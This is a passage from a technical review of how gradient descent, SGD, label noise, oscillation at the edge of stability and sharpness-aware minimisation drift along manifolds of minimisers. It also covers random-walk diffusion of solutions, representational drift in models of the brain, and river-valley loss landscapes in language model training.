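| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 1.17 |

The swings grow until λ falls below 1.33 and then die out, leaving x at 0.41, well short of the widest point at x = 0. Label noise would have moved x all the way to 0, because it keeps the parameters off Γ however wide the valley is. The slow SDE does not include this oscillation because it describes the limit as η goes to zero, where ηλ₁ is far below 2.

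### A normal form near the flattest solutions

MacDonald and Vidal prove how this motion ends for square loss with any number of examples. They consider the set F of points on Γ where λ₁ has a local minimum, with value λ*, and step sizes close to 2/λ*. Near F they find a normal form, which is a choice of coordinates that makes the update simple. The coordinate x gives the position along Γ, y₁ is roughly the displacement along the top eigenvector, and y′ contains the displacements in the other normal directions. Apart from smaller terms, one step of gradient descent is

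x → x − ζ y₁² ∇_Γ λ₁(x)

y₁ → (1 − ηλ₁(x)) y₁ + y₁³

y′ → (I − ηΛ(x)) y′.

The first line is gradient descent on λ₁ along Γ, with a step size of ζy₁², where ζ is positive near F. In the second line, the factor 1 − ηλ₁ is close to −1, so y₁ changes sign at each step. The cubic term has the opposite sign to the linear term and limits the growth of the oscillation. The matrix Λ in the third line contains the smaller curvatures. The directions with these curvatures are stable, so y′ shrinks exponentially and only the largest curvature affects the drift.

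The proof needs four assumptions:

- The output gradients are linearly independent at every exact fit, so Γ is a smooth manifold.
- On F, λ₁ is larger than the second eigenvalue. Where the two are equal, λ₁ may not be differentiable.
- F is itself a smooth manifold, and λ₁ rises quadratically in every direction along Γ that leaves F. Parameters displaced from F along the top eigenvector must also stay on such a line under gradient descent.
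- A particular combination of third and fourth derivatives of the loss, called α, is positive on F and has zero slope there.

The hyperbola uv = 1 meets all four conditions, with λ* = 2 and α = 8 at (1, 1). The straight valley with λ = 1 + x² fails the last one because the loss at its widest point is exactly quadratic in y, so α = 0 and nothing limits the size of the oscillations.

The outcome depends on whether η is below, at or above 2/λ*, which is 1 for the hyperbola. In that example, each step still multiplies the imbalance Δ = u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)² without noise, so oscillation of uv around 1 makes u and v more equal.

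**Below the threshold**, the swings may grow at first, but the drift lowers λ₁ below 2/η. The parameters then converge exponentially to an exact fit that is not the flattest, unless x starts on F. With η = 0.9 on the hyperbola, training can end at any point where |Δ| is below about 0.97. The initial phase lasts at most about 1/y₁² steps, times a factor that grows without limit as η approaches 2/λ*.

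**At the threshold**, the parameters converge slowly to F, with their distance from it after k steps proportional to 1/√k. On the hyperbola, λ₁ is slightly above 2, which keeps the swings going, and the excess and the swings shrink together. For large k, Δ is about √(2/k), or 0.014 after 10,000 steps.

**Slightly above the threshold**, the parameters converge exponentially to a cycle between two points on opposite sides of F, each at a distance of order √(ηλ* − 2) from it. On the hyperbola with η = 1.05, u and v become equal while uv alternates between 1.19 and 0.76. The parameters then oscillate around the flattest solution, so the model never fits the data exactly. Lowering the learning rate afterwards would let it fit exactly.

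MacDonald and Vidal also prove that the assumptions hold for factorising a fully known matrix into L layers, if the matrix has full rank, its largest singular value σ₁ is distinct and no layer is narrower than the output. At the flattest solutions, every layer scales the strongest pattern by σ₁^(1/L), but there are many ways to divide the scaling of the weaker patterns among the layers. Two 2 × 2 layers, for example, have eight parameters, and Γ has four dimensions and F has two. The trace of H still varies along F, so label noise would keep moving the parameters there, although oscillation no longer favours any direction.

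The experiments used three layers of 2 × 2 matrices, with five runs in each regime. All the runs matched the predictions, including the 1/√k decay at the threshold and the two-point cycle above it. But the theorems are only local and do not show that training gets near F. Earlier work indicates that even larger steps lead to longer cycles and chaos. The result extends a 2025 theorem for a single output and an isolated flattest point, and fixes a flaw in that theorem's proof.

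### Steps that do not shrink

Some algorithms oscillate around Γ at any learning rate. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) analysed two of them. The first, normalised gradient descent, divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η. The second is ordinary gradient descent on √L, whose slope does not vanish as the parameters approach Γ.

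In the straight valley, normalised gradient descent ends up jumping back and forth across the floor. Each jump has length η, so the average distance from the floor is η/2, even if the jumps are not centred on it. Close to the floor, a step at height y changes x by about −ηλ′|y|/(2λ). The average drift is therefore

−η²λ′/(4λ) = −(η²/4)(ln λ)′,

which equals the drift from isotropic noise with variance 1. For gradient descent on √L, the jumps have length η√(λ/2), and the same calculation gives −(η²/8)λ′.

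With several normal directions, isotropic noise reduces the product of all the curvatures, but normalised gradient descent and gradient descent on √L reduce only the largest, λ₁. Arora and colleagues show that repeated overshooting turns the gradient towards the top eigenvector. They then apply the projection Φ of Li and colleagues, treating each step as a perturbation in that direction. Over T/η² steps, normalised gradient descent follows gradient descent on ¼ ln λ₁ along Γ, and gradient descent on √L follows gradient descent on ⅛λ₁ along Γ.

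The theorem requires λ₁ to be larger than the second eigenvalue everywhere on Γ. The proof also adds an occasional random perturbation of order η^100 to keep the component along the top eigenvector from getting too small. At η = 0.1 this is about 10^(−100), far too small to cause the drift, and experiments without the perturbation agreed with the predictions.

### Oscillation while the loss is still falling

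In neural networks, gradient descent often starts to oscillate long before it reaches Γ. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that λ₁ tends to rise to about 2/η during full-batch training and then stays near that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. The rise in λ₁ is called progressive sharpening, and the regime that follows is called the edge of stability.

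Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why λ₁ stops rising. Let z be the displacement along the top eigenvector and s = λ₁ − 2/η the excess sharpness. Their simplified equations are

zₖ₊₁ = −(1 + ηsₖ) zₖ

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + η(a − ½b zₖ²).

Here a = −∇L · ∇λ₁ measures how fast descent on the loss raises λ₁, and b = ‖∇λ₁‖². When s is positive, the swings in z grow. Once z² exceeds 2a/b, the swings lower λ₁ faster than progressive sharpening raises it. After s becomes negative, the swings shrink and the cycle can begin again. Damian, Nichani and Lee note that work on SGD uses the same third-order effect, but there noise rather than instability causes the oscillation.

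On Γ the gradient is zero, so a = 0 and the cycle does not restart. For small excesses, s² + ½bz² then stays approximately constant under the equations. So if the swings start small, λ₁ ends about as far below 2/η as it started above it. In the valley example, it started 0.16 above and ended 0.17 below.

The full theorem says that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping λ₁ at most 2/η. It covers about 1/(η√a) steps and allows only one unstable direction. With several, the individual swings can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by predicting only the average path. Averaging the gradient over the swings, with time measured in steps, gives the central flow

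dθ/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ² ∇λ₁],

where σ² is the mean square of z. The second term is the same force that noise produces when it acts only along the top eigenvector. For noise, the equation for the fluctuations determines σ². Here Cohen and colleagues instead choose the value that keeps λ₁ at 2/η, which is σ² = 2a/b. If descent on the loss would lower λ₁ by itself, σ² is zero.

When several eigenvalues of H reach 2/η, a covariance matrix C replaces σ², and ½σ²∇λ₁ becomes ½∇tr(CH), with C held fixed when taking the gradient. Three conditions determine C: no eigenvalue of H exceeds 2/η, oscillations occur only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and the variance is nonnegative in every direction.

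Cohen and colleagues derived these equations informally and tested them on several kinds of network. In one run, an image classifier reached the edge of stability after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached 2/η around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters and predicted the variance of the swings in each direction, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The predictions were less accurate for very large learning rates, and sudden spikes in the loss could also disrupt them, more often with cross-entropy than with square loss.

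The central flow is stationary on Γ because a and σ² are zero there. It therefore explains how oscillation affects the approach to Γ, and thus where on Γ training arrives. The normal form describes the oscillations that remain near the flattest solutions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

An algorithm can also create the displacement deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced to find flatter solutions, takes the gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill:

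θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ + ρ gₖ/‖gₖ‖), with gₖ = ∇L(θₖ).

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved that full-batch SAM follows gradient descent on λ₁ along Γ. The drift per step is

−(ηρ²/2) ∇_Γ λ₁,

which is the straight-valley formula with ρ² in place of y². The parameters themselves stay much closer to Γ than ρ. In a quadratic valley their distance settles at ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁), which is about 0.00005 for η = 0.01, ρ = 0.001 and λ₁ = 10.

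The displacement follows the top eigenvector because SAM also overshoots. In an eigenvector direction with curvature h, one step in a quadratic valley multiplies the gradient by

1 − ηh − ηρh²/‖g‖.

As the gradient g shrinks, the last term grows and makes the factor negative. The term is largest in the steepest direction, where it can keep the swings going while swings in other directions die out. This can happen even when ordinary gradient descent is stable, so the drift continues after λ₁ falls below 2/η.

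This result is surprising because minimising the loss at the displaced point would select solutions with a small *smallest* nonzero eigenvalue, since it could also turn the displacement towards the direction of lowest nonzero curvature. SAM instead treats the displacement as fixed when computing the gradient, much as the semi-gradient of SGD treats the covariance as fixed.

With one example per step, SAM reduces the trace of H instead. At an exact fit, the loss of a single example curves in only one direction, so its gradient nearby lies along that direction. The average of this curvature over the examples is tr H. Wen and colleagues leave intermediate batch sizes open, because two examples in one batch can have different steep directions, and the batch gradient need not align with either.

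The full-batch theorem also requires ρ to be much smaller than η. The drift is then much slower than η³ per step, so for small η it is slower than the drift from label noise of fixed size. The theorem for single examples does not have this restriction.

### Comparing the sources of displacement

In the table, the drift per step is minus the speed factor times the slope of the quantity along Γ. For SAM, the size is the distance from the current parameters to the point where SAM computes the gradient.

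| Source of displacement | Typical size | Speed factor | Quantity reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | √(ηδ²/2) in every normal direction | η²δ²/4 | tr H |
| Isotropic noise | √(ησ²/(2h)) in a direction of curvature h | η²σ²/4 | Sum of ln h |
| Gradient descent with ηλ₁ near 2 | \|y₁\|, which changes during training | ηy₁²/2 | λ₁, often only until it is below 2/η |
| Normalised gradient descent | η/2 | η²/4 | ln λ₁ |
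| Gradient descent on √L | (η/2)√(λ₁/2) | η²/8 | λ₁ |
| Full-batch SAM | ρ | ηρ²/2 | λ₁ |
| SAM with one example per step | ρ | ηρ²/2 | tr H |

A displacement spread over all the normal directions reduces a quantity that depends on every curvature, whereas one along the top eigenvector reduces only λ₁. In the valley ½(e^(2x)y₁² + e^(−x)y₂²), for example, label noise leads to x ≈ −0.23, where the trace is smallest. Full-batch SAM instead moves x towards 0, where the two curvatures are equal and λ₁, the larger of the two, is smallest. But λ₁ is not differentiable at x = 0, so the theorem covers only the approach to that point.

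### Noise and oscillation together

Training with minibatches can involve both effects. Cohen and colleagues left a central flow for SGD as an open problem. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, however, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) extended the equations for z and s to include noise and explained why small batches make λ₁ settle below 2/η.

Progressive sharpening still requires the mean square of z to be 2a/b, or λ₁ would keep rising. Noise supplies part of this displacement, so the valley does not have to be at the point of instability. The steady variance derived earlier for noise of variance σ² is ησ²/[λ₁(2 − ηλ₁)], which grows rapidly as λ₁ approaches 2/η. Setting it equal to 2a/b gives

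λ₁ ≈ 2/η − ηbσ²/(4a).

Liao and colleagues derive this formula. It also supports a suggestion by Damian, Nichani and Lee, who expected the finite-step regulariser for label noise to act as a barrier near 2/η and to balance progressive sharpening somewhat below that value.

Liao and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which 2/η = 200. In a fully connected network, λ₁ settled at about 208 with the full batch, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The formula predicts a gap proportional to B^(−1), where B is the batch size, because the noise variance scales that way. In the fully connected network, the gap was proportional to B^(−1.27), but the measured noise variance was proportional to B^(−1.21), which accounts for most of the departure from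 B^(−1).

This supports the predicted link between the noise and the gap, but not the exact size of the gap, which is sensitive to errors in measuring a. The derivation also treats a, b and the noise variance as constant and ignores correlations between z² and s. λ₁ may not even reach a steady value, since the 2021 study of the edge of stability found that it does not always settle under SGD.

Minibatch training can also become unstable while λ₁ is below 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) measures the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, and calls the average batch sharpness. If batch sharpness is more than slightly above 2/η, the expected squared gradient of the minibatches grows exponentially at first.

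As the model approaches an exact fit, a goes to zero. With minibatch noise alone, σ² also goes to zero, and the formula no longer determines where λ₁ settles. With label noise, σ² stays positive and the predicted gap grows without limit, so there is no balance near 2/η. Nothing then raises λ₁ to offset the effect of the noise, and the ordinary drift along Γ dominates.

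## What motion remains once the drift has stopped?

Once the effective drift has stopped, gradient noise can keep the parameters moving along Γ in an unbiased random walk. How far they go depends on where the drift is zero. On the hyperbola uv = 1, label noise shrinks the imbalance to zero, so eventually the parameters move only across the valley. But if the drift is zero on a continuous set of solutions, nothing pulls the parameters back, and they can wander over the whole set.

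### Two rates of diffusion

The diffusion coefficient D is half the mean squared displacement per step in a given direction. After k independent steps, the mean squared displacement is 2Dk.

If the noise at points on Γ has a tangential component with variance σ², as isotropic noise does, the diffusion coefficient D is η²σ²/2. Gradient descent then takes on the order of 1/η² steps to wander a distance of about 1 along Γ, which is about as long as the drift takes.

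Label noise can have a tangential part near an exact fit, though not at one. Suppose that at a normal displacement z, each example moves the parameters along Γ by ηGz, where G varies randomly between examples. G averages to zero because the full gradient near Γ is Hz to first order, which has no tangential part. The variance of the movement per step is η²⟨G²⟩⟨z²⟩. Since ⟨z²⟩ is itself of order η, the diffusion coefficient D is of order η³, and the resulting random walk takes about 1/η³ steps to cover a distance of 1. At η = 0.001, the drift takes about a million steps and the random walk about a billion.

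The slow SDE leaves out the slower walk because the walk's variance over T/η² steps is only of order η, which vanishes as the step size η goes to zero.

If the drift near an isolated point where it stops pulls a displacement x back by η²cx per step, the steady variance of x is D/(η²c). This variance does not shrink as η decreases when D is of order η², but it is of order η when D is of order η³.

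| Tangential noise | D per step | Steps to wander a distance of 1 | Spread around an isolated stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present on Γ | Order η² | About 1/η² | Does not shrink with η |
| Only away from Γ | Order η³ | About 1/η³ | Order √η |

Other kinds of noise can make the drift faster. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, study dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step. Dropout changes the average gradient, so if its noise has a small variance σ², the drift takes only about 1/(ησ²) steps. Minibatch noise alone, by contrast, vanishes at an exact fit, so it causes no wandering there.

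Trained networks keep moving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), Kunin and colleagues resumed training five convolutional networks for ten more passes through the data. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting parameters kept growing as a power of the number of steps. If the parameters had only been fluctuating across a valley, this distance would eventually have levelled off. But the distance alone does not distinguish a random walk from a slow drift, so a solvable model is more informative.

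### Solutions that differ by a rotation

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated the random walk in a model of the olfactory system in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023). Neuroscientists had found that the brain's responses to a stimulus can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, which they call representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) adds the condition that the change must not be mean-reverting, which excludes fluctuations across a valley. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, representational drift is a random walk, not an effective drift.

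The network is linear and learns to reproduce its input. An input x with n entries produces a hidden representation h = Ux with p entries, where p is at least n, and the output is WUx. Each SGD step uses one new example and the loss

½‖x − WUx‖² + (μ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²),

where μ is the strength of weight decay. For inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the minimisers satisfy

U = Wᵀ and WWᵀ = (1 − μ)I.

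The network therefore outputs (1 − μ)x, slightly less than its input. Because it never fits the data exactly, the gradient noise persists.

Moving along Γ rotates all the hidden representations together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. W turns with them, so the output does not change. All the solutions are rotations of one another and have the same curvatures, so none is flatter than the rest, and the remaining motion is a pure random walk. Ziyin and colleagues showed that rescaling symmetries instead produce a biased flow towards balance, but here weight decay removes the rescaling symmetry and leaves only the rotations.

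On Γ, the gradient noise is proportional to μ and entirely normal. For Gaussian inputs, the resulting fluctuations have variance ημ² in each normal direction that the noise reaches. They change the lengths of the representations and the angles between them. At a displaced point, the gradient also has a tangential part, proportional to μ times the displacement. One step therefore rotates the representations by an angle whose variance is of order η² · μ² · ημ² = η³μ⁴. The exact coefficient for the rotation of one representation towards another is

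D = η³μ⁴(n + 2) / [16(1 − μ)],

and the total for one representation, over all n − 1 directions, is n − 1 times this.

With n = 10, μ = 0.04 and η = 0.005, a typical rotation of one radian would take about 2 × 10¹¹ steps. The estimate 1/η³ gives only 8 million steps because it leaves out the factor μ⁴. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov still measured the walk by averaging small rotations over more than 10,000 simulated runs, and the measured coefficients closely matched the formula.

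SGD also explores only part of Γ. With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, Γ has 145 dimensions, but SGD moves only in the 45 that rotate the representations within the space they already occupy. Isotropic noise added to the weights would explore all 145.

The rotation affects anything that reads the hidden layer directly. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a linear decoder trained on the initial representations quickly lost accuracy during a random walk on Γ, although the network's own output stayed the same. *Stability through plasticity*, by Natrajan and Fitzgerald, models representational drift as diffusion in directions that do not affect the output, and suggests that this drift can also be beneficial, by making the representations of different memories overlap less.

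### Frequent stimuli wander more slowly

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then presented one stimulus with probability α and drew the other, background stimuli from a Gaussian distribution. The representation of the frequent stimulus wandered more slowly than those of the background stimuli. For α = ½, small μ and many inputs, their formulas give the frequent stimulus's representation a diffusion coefficient 46% as large as a background stimulus's, and the variance of its length is a tenth as large.

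The frequent stimulus makes every representation wander faster in absolute terms. At α = ½, the coefficient is 8 times its value at α = 0 for the background stimuli and 3.7 times for the frequent one. The background stimuli appear in only half of the steps, so the data pull their representations back less strongly and weight decay leaves larger errors.

In the model, the representation of a more frequent stimulus wanders more slowly. This agrees with an experiment by Schoonover and colleagues, in which the representation of a more familiar odour changed more slowly in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells. The model shows that sampling noise alone can produce this pattern, but not that it is the cause in the brain.

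### Inputs that a network has learned to ignore

In the first model, the persistent noise came from weight decay. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that it can also come from the parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore.

Oja's rule shows how this works. It trains a one-layer network y = Wx, with n inputs and m outputs, by the update

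ΔW = η y (x − Wᵀy)ᵀ.

The network learns the m directions in which the input varies most and ignores the other n − m. Any rotation of the outputs gives an equally good solution. If x∥ is the part of an input in the relevant directions and x⊥ the part in the ignored ones, the update at a solution is

ΔW = η W x∥ x⊥ᵀ.

The weights don't change on an input with no ignored part, because there is nothing to correct, or on an input with only an ignored part, because it produces no output. An input with both ignored and unignored parts pushes the weights off Γ in a normal direction.

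Suppose the input is Gaussian, with variance 1 in the relevant directions and q < 1 in the ignored ones. The variance of each kick, divided by η², is then q and the curvature is 1 − q, so the steady variance of each normal displacement is ηq/[2(1 − q)]. At a displaced point, another mixed input also rotates the outputs. Adding up the contributions of all the ignored directions gives

D = η³(n − m)q² / [8(1 − q)]

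for the rotation of one output representation towards another. One factor of q comes from the displacement and the other from the input that turns it into a rotation. With n = 50, m = 30, q = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a representation typically rotates by one radian in about 620,000 steps. If q = 0, it does not move at all.

Pashakhanloo found the same dependence on η in three other networks. Similarity Matching reaches the same solutions as Oja's rule, but each of its connections changes using only local signals. The third network is a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input into p < n hidden units and reconstructs it. The fourth is a two-layer network trained with weight decay on a linear task that uses k of the n input directions. For small q and μ, the total diffusion coefficients of one representation are as follows:

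| Network | Total diffusion coefficient |
|---|---|
| Oja's rule and Similarity Matching | η³q²(m − 1)(n − m)/8 |
| Autoencoder | η³q²(p − 1)(n − p)/32 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | η³μ⁴(k − 1)[k + 2 + (n − k)q/2]/16 |

When k = n, the input has no irrelevant dimensions, and only the two-layer network keeps wandering along the manifold of solutions. Its diffusion coefficient is then the same as in the earlier model with weight decay.

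For the other three, the formulas predict that the rate first rises and then falls as the number of output or hidden units grows. More units allow more rotations but leave fewer input directions that the network ignores, and those directions supply the noise. Pashakhanloo confirmed this on MNIST digits reduced to 20 dimensions, where the wandering stopped once the network represented all 20. The calculations cover only linear networks, but in a simulated nonlinear network whose outputs were positions on a ring, increasing the variance of irrelevant inputs also made the hidden representations change faster.

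Random changes to the weights themselves have different effects. To model noisy synapses, Pashakhanloo added Gaussian noise with variance ησ² to every weight at every step. Part of this noise is tangential to Γ, so it adds ησ²/4 to D even without normal displacements. The resulting diffusion has the same rate in all directions of rotation, and that rate increases steadily with the number of outputs. In the example with 50 inputs, the two sources are about equally strong when the added noise changes each weight by about 0.0003 per step. An experimenter could in principle tell them apart by varying the amount of irrelevant stimulation.

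### Directed motion before the random walk

These models start after the effective drift has ended. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, also followed networks through the earlier stages. Their main network had one hidden layer and predicted what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. After the loss levelled off, they continued training with Gaussian noise added to every update.

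The hidden units developed preferred positions in the corridor, like place cells in the brain. Over a much longer period, more and more units became inactive for every input, while the rest carried more information about position. Ratzon and colleagues distinguish three overlapping phases:

| Phase | Performance | Activity statistics | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Changing | Changing | Changing |
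| Directed drift | Steady | Changing | Changing |
| Null drift | Steady | Steady | Changing |

The loss of active units fits the theory for isotropic noise, in which the drift affects the smallest curvatures most. A hidden unit that is inactive for every input contributes only zeros to the Hessian H, so switching a unit off removes several positive eigenvalues. This also changes the rank of H, which violates an assumption of the slow SDE. The theory can therefore describe the approach to the point where a unit switches off, but not the whole process.

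Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, noise and learning rules. Nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed motion. Label noise switched off fewer units but still made activity sparser and reduced the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Gradient descent without noise produced no change after convergence.

The type of noise should also affect how clearly the last two phases, the drift and the random walk, separate. With isotropic noise, both take on the order of 1/η² steps, so they can overlap heavily. If tangential noise appears only away from Γ, the random walk takes about 1/η times as long as the drift.

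Ratzon and colleagues also examined four sets of recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells, in mice and rats that were new to an environment or had known it for only a few days. In all four, the number or fraction of active cells or place cells fell while the remaining cells became more informative about position. In a fifth set, from mice that had known the environment for six to nine days, both measures were steady. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that most experiments start too late to observe the directed phase. The recordings are consistent with this account but do not show which learning rule the brain uses or where its noise comes from.

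### How fast normalised networks spread over Γ

If Γ is bounded and noise acts in all its tangent directions, the random walk eventually mixes, meaning that the probability of finding the parameters in each part of Γ settles to a value that does not depend on the starting point. The scaling argument gives a mixing time of about 1/η² steps for ordinary SGD. Normalisation layers combined with weight decay can shorten this to about 1/(ημ) steps.

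Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network so that its output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, not on its length r. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights and proportional to 1/r. Let g be the size of the noisy gradient at r = 1. Each gradient step raises r² by η²g²/r², and weight decay lowers it by about 2ημr². The two effects balance when

r⁴ = ηg²/(2μ).

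At this length, one step turns the weights by an angle of about

ηg/r² = √(2ημ).

The squared angle per step is 2ημ, so a random walk takes on the order of 1/(ημ) steps to turn the weights substantially. This estimate doesn't depend on g or the starting length. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the stationary distribution also depends on the product ημ.

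Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, proved this scaling in the limit of small ημ. They apply Katzenberger's theorem to weights divided by their expected length, and use a clock that advances with the squared angular step. Reaching time T on this clock takes

ln[1 + (2μ/η)(e^(2T) − 1)] / (4ημ)

steps. For large T, this is about [2T + ln(2μ/η)]/(4ημ), where the logarithm accounts for the time that the weights need to shrink to their steady length. With η = 0.001 and μ = 0.05, the shrinking takes about 23,000 steps, and each further unit of T takes 10,000. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and their angular steps keep shrinking, so the number of steps increases exponentially with T.

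In a test with ten parameters, the exact fits of unit length formed a circle. Sixty runs at each of three learning rates spread around this circle as the formula predicts. Including the logarithm improved the agreement.

The proof requires the noise to act in every tangent direction of Γ. Neither minibatch noise nor label noise with square loss does this where the model fits the data exactly. If the tangential noise appears only away from Γ, replacing η with √(ημ) in the earlier scaling argument gives an estimate of about (ημ)^(−3/2) steps instead.

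The theorem also assumes that Γ is connected. Li, Wang and Wang (2024) removed this assumption in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*. They proved that the weights very probably reach equilibrium on the piece of Γ whose basin they started in, and that leaving the basin takes exponentially long as ημ goes to zero. They also trained a network with 1,786 parameters on 1,280 MNIST images, 15 times from each of two starting points. Each run lasted 800,000 steps, which is about 780 times 1/(ημ) for their η = μ = 1/32. The distances between runs levelled off, at a much higher value for runs from different starting points than for runs from the same one.

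This suggests two separate equilibria, but both may contain the same functions, because renumbering the hidden units also gives distant parameters with the same output. In the same experiment, averaging the weights of the 15 runs lowered the loss at first, but the improvement disappeared after a few thousand steps. Li, Wang and Wang expected this, because the average of points spread over a curved set generally lies off the set.

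Even after their distribution has settled, the parameters may keep circulating, so that their motion looks different forwards and backwards. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) shows that this circulation, called a steady probability current, is compatible with the balance between gradient steps and weight decay. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Itin measured a difference between the forward and reversed order of successive parameter settings. Such a difference rules out a time-reversible equilibrium, but the measurements covered limited periods, and some of these networks may not have fully settled.

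## Do large networks drift this way, and do they generalise better for it?

Real networks meet some of the theory's conditions, and in several experiments curvature fell while the training loss hardly changed. It is much less clear whether the lower curvature improved test results. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers and from language models that are tiny by 2026 standards, because observing the drift requires long training runs and measuring curvature takes a lot of computation.

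### Few exact zeros

The theory assumes that the curvature in each direction at a solution is either zero or clearly positive. The Hessians of trained networks don't divide so neatly. Huang and Deng describe them as having a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. Where a positive curvature h is as small as η, the fluctuations take about as many steps to settle as the drift takes to have an effect.

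In practice, the division into tangent and normal directions depends on the length of the run. After k steps, the fluctuations have settled in directions where ηhk is much larger than 1, and the curvature has had almost no effect in directions where ηhk is much smaller than 1. If many eigenvalues h fall between these extremes, the two time scales overlap and the slow SDE is at best a rough approximation.

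The curvature across the valley can also vanish, which stops the drift. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests this in models with one or two parameters, trained on noisy labels. In one model, the output changes in proportion to the distance from a line of solutions. Noise pushes the parameters off this line, and the gradient then moves them in a zigzag towards the flattest point, much as in the straight valley ½λ(x)y². In another model, the output changes with the square of the distance, so the output gradient is zero on the line. The noise therefore vanishes there, and SGD gets stuck.

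### Fluctuations along Hessian eigenvectors

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, measured how SGD spreads out along individual eigenvectors of H. They trained each network, reduced the remaining gradient with full-batch steps, and started many independent SGD runs from the resulting point. Their theory assumes that the gradient noise has variance γ(h + ε) in a direction of curvature h, where γ is a constant and ε is small. For small steps, the variance of the displacement after k steps is then about

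(ηγ/2)(1 + ε/h)(1 − e^(−2ηhk)).

In steep directions, this levels off at about ηγ/2 whatever the curvature, as it does under label noise. Where ηhk is small, it keeps growing at a rate of about η²γ(h + ε) per step. Ignashin and colleagues use the formula to explain Feng and Tu's earlier finding that fluctuations are smaller in flatter directions. They argue that the fluctuations in those directions hadn't had time to grow.

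An MNIST classifier with 386 parameters was small enough for its whole Hessian to be computed. The largest eigenvalue was about 6, and most of the others were close to zero or slightly negative. Across 1,000 runs, displacements along different eigenvectors were nearly uncorrelated. Their variance levelled off in steep directions and kept growing in flat ones. A small language model trained on Shakespeare behaved the same way, although the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian was about 217.

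In 50 runs of a language model with 6.6 million parameters, the variance along each of the 20 steepest eigenvectors levelled off at roughly the same value, which was approximately proportional to η. A version of the formula with a finite-step correction had a median error below 10%. However, the 20 curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, so this is a weak test of whether the variance depends on curvature.

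These results support the theory of motion across the valley but do not test the drift along it. The runs with the larger model lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, whereas 1/η² was 10,000 steps at the highest learning rate and a million at the lowest. Ignashin and colleagues also could not examine this model's flat directions, because H still had negative eigenvalues, so the reference point was not a minimum. The model had also learned little, since its validation loss of 6.63 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among 760 tokens.

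### A valley floor that slopes

Large language models rarely reach a minimum, because training usually ends while the loss is still falling. Their loss also stays well above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the loss landscape as a river valley, with steep hillsides and a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill. The gradient on the river points along the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The river is not a solution manifold, because this gradient is not zero.

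Noise then adds to the pull of the slope, as in the earlier example of drift against a slope. For the loss c(x) + ½λ(x)y², the average change in x per step is

−η [c′(x) + ½λ′(x)V],

where V is again the average of y². The first term contributes order η and the second only order η², so the noise matters only where the floor is nearly level or where many normal directions act together.

Wen, Li and colleagues use the river valley to explain a common learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and then falls quickly. At a high rate, the parameters move fast along the river, but large fluctuations up the hillsides hide this progress. When the rate falls, the fluctuations shrink and the loss drops sharply.

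Their theorem for SGD covers a straight river with noise of variance σ² in every direction except along the river. The expected loss is the loss on the river plus a term proportional to η and to the number of steep directions. The theorem gives ησ²/2 for each steep direction, but the steady variance derived earlier gives half of that. The proof also assumes that third derivatives are small, so the effect of changing curvature, which causes the drift, appears only in the error terms.

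They looked for such a valley in a real model by training GPT-2 with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate. They computed the loss along the straight line between the parameters after 20 billion tokens and those after 25 billion. The loss dipped between the two points, as it would between opposite hillsides. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from one point to the other. Both curves are consistent with a river valley, but neither shows whether the valley widens or narrows downstream, which determines the direction of the noise-induced force.

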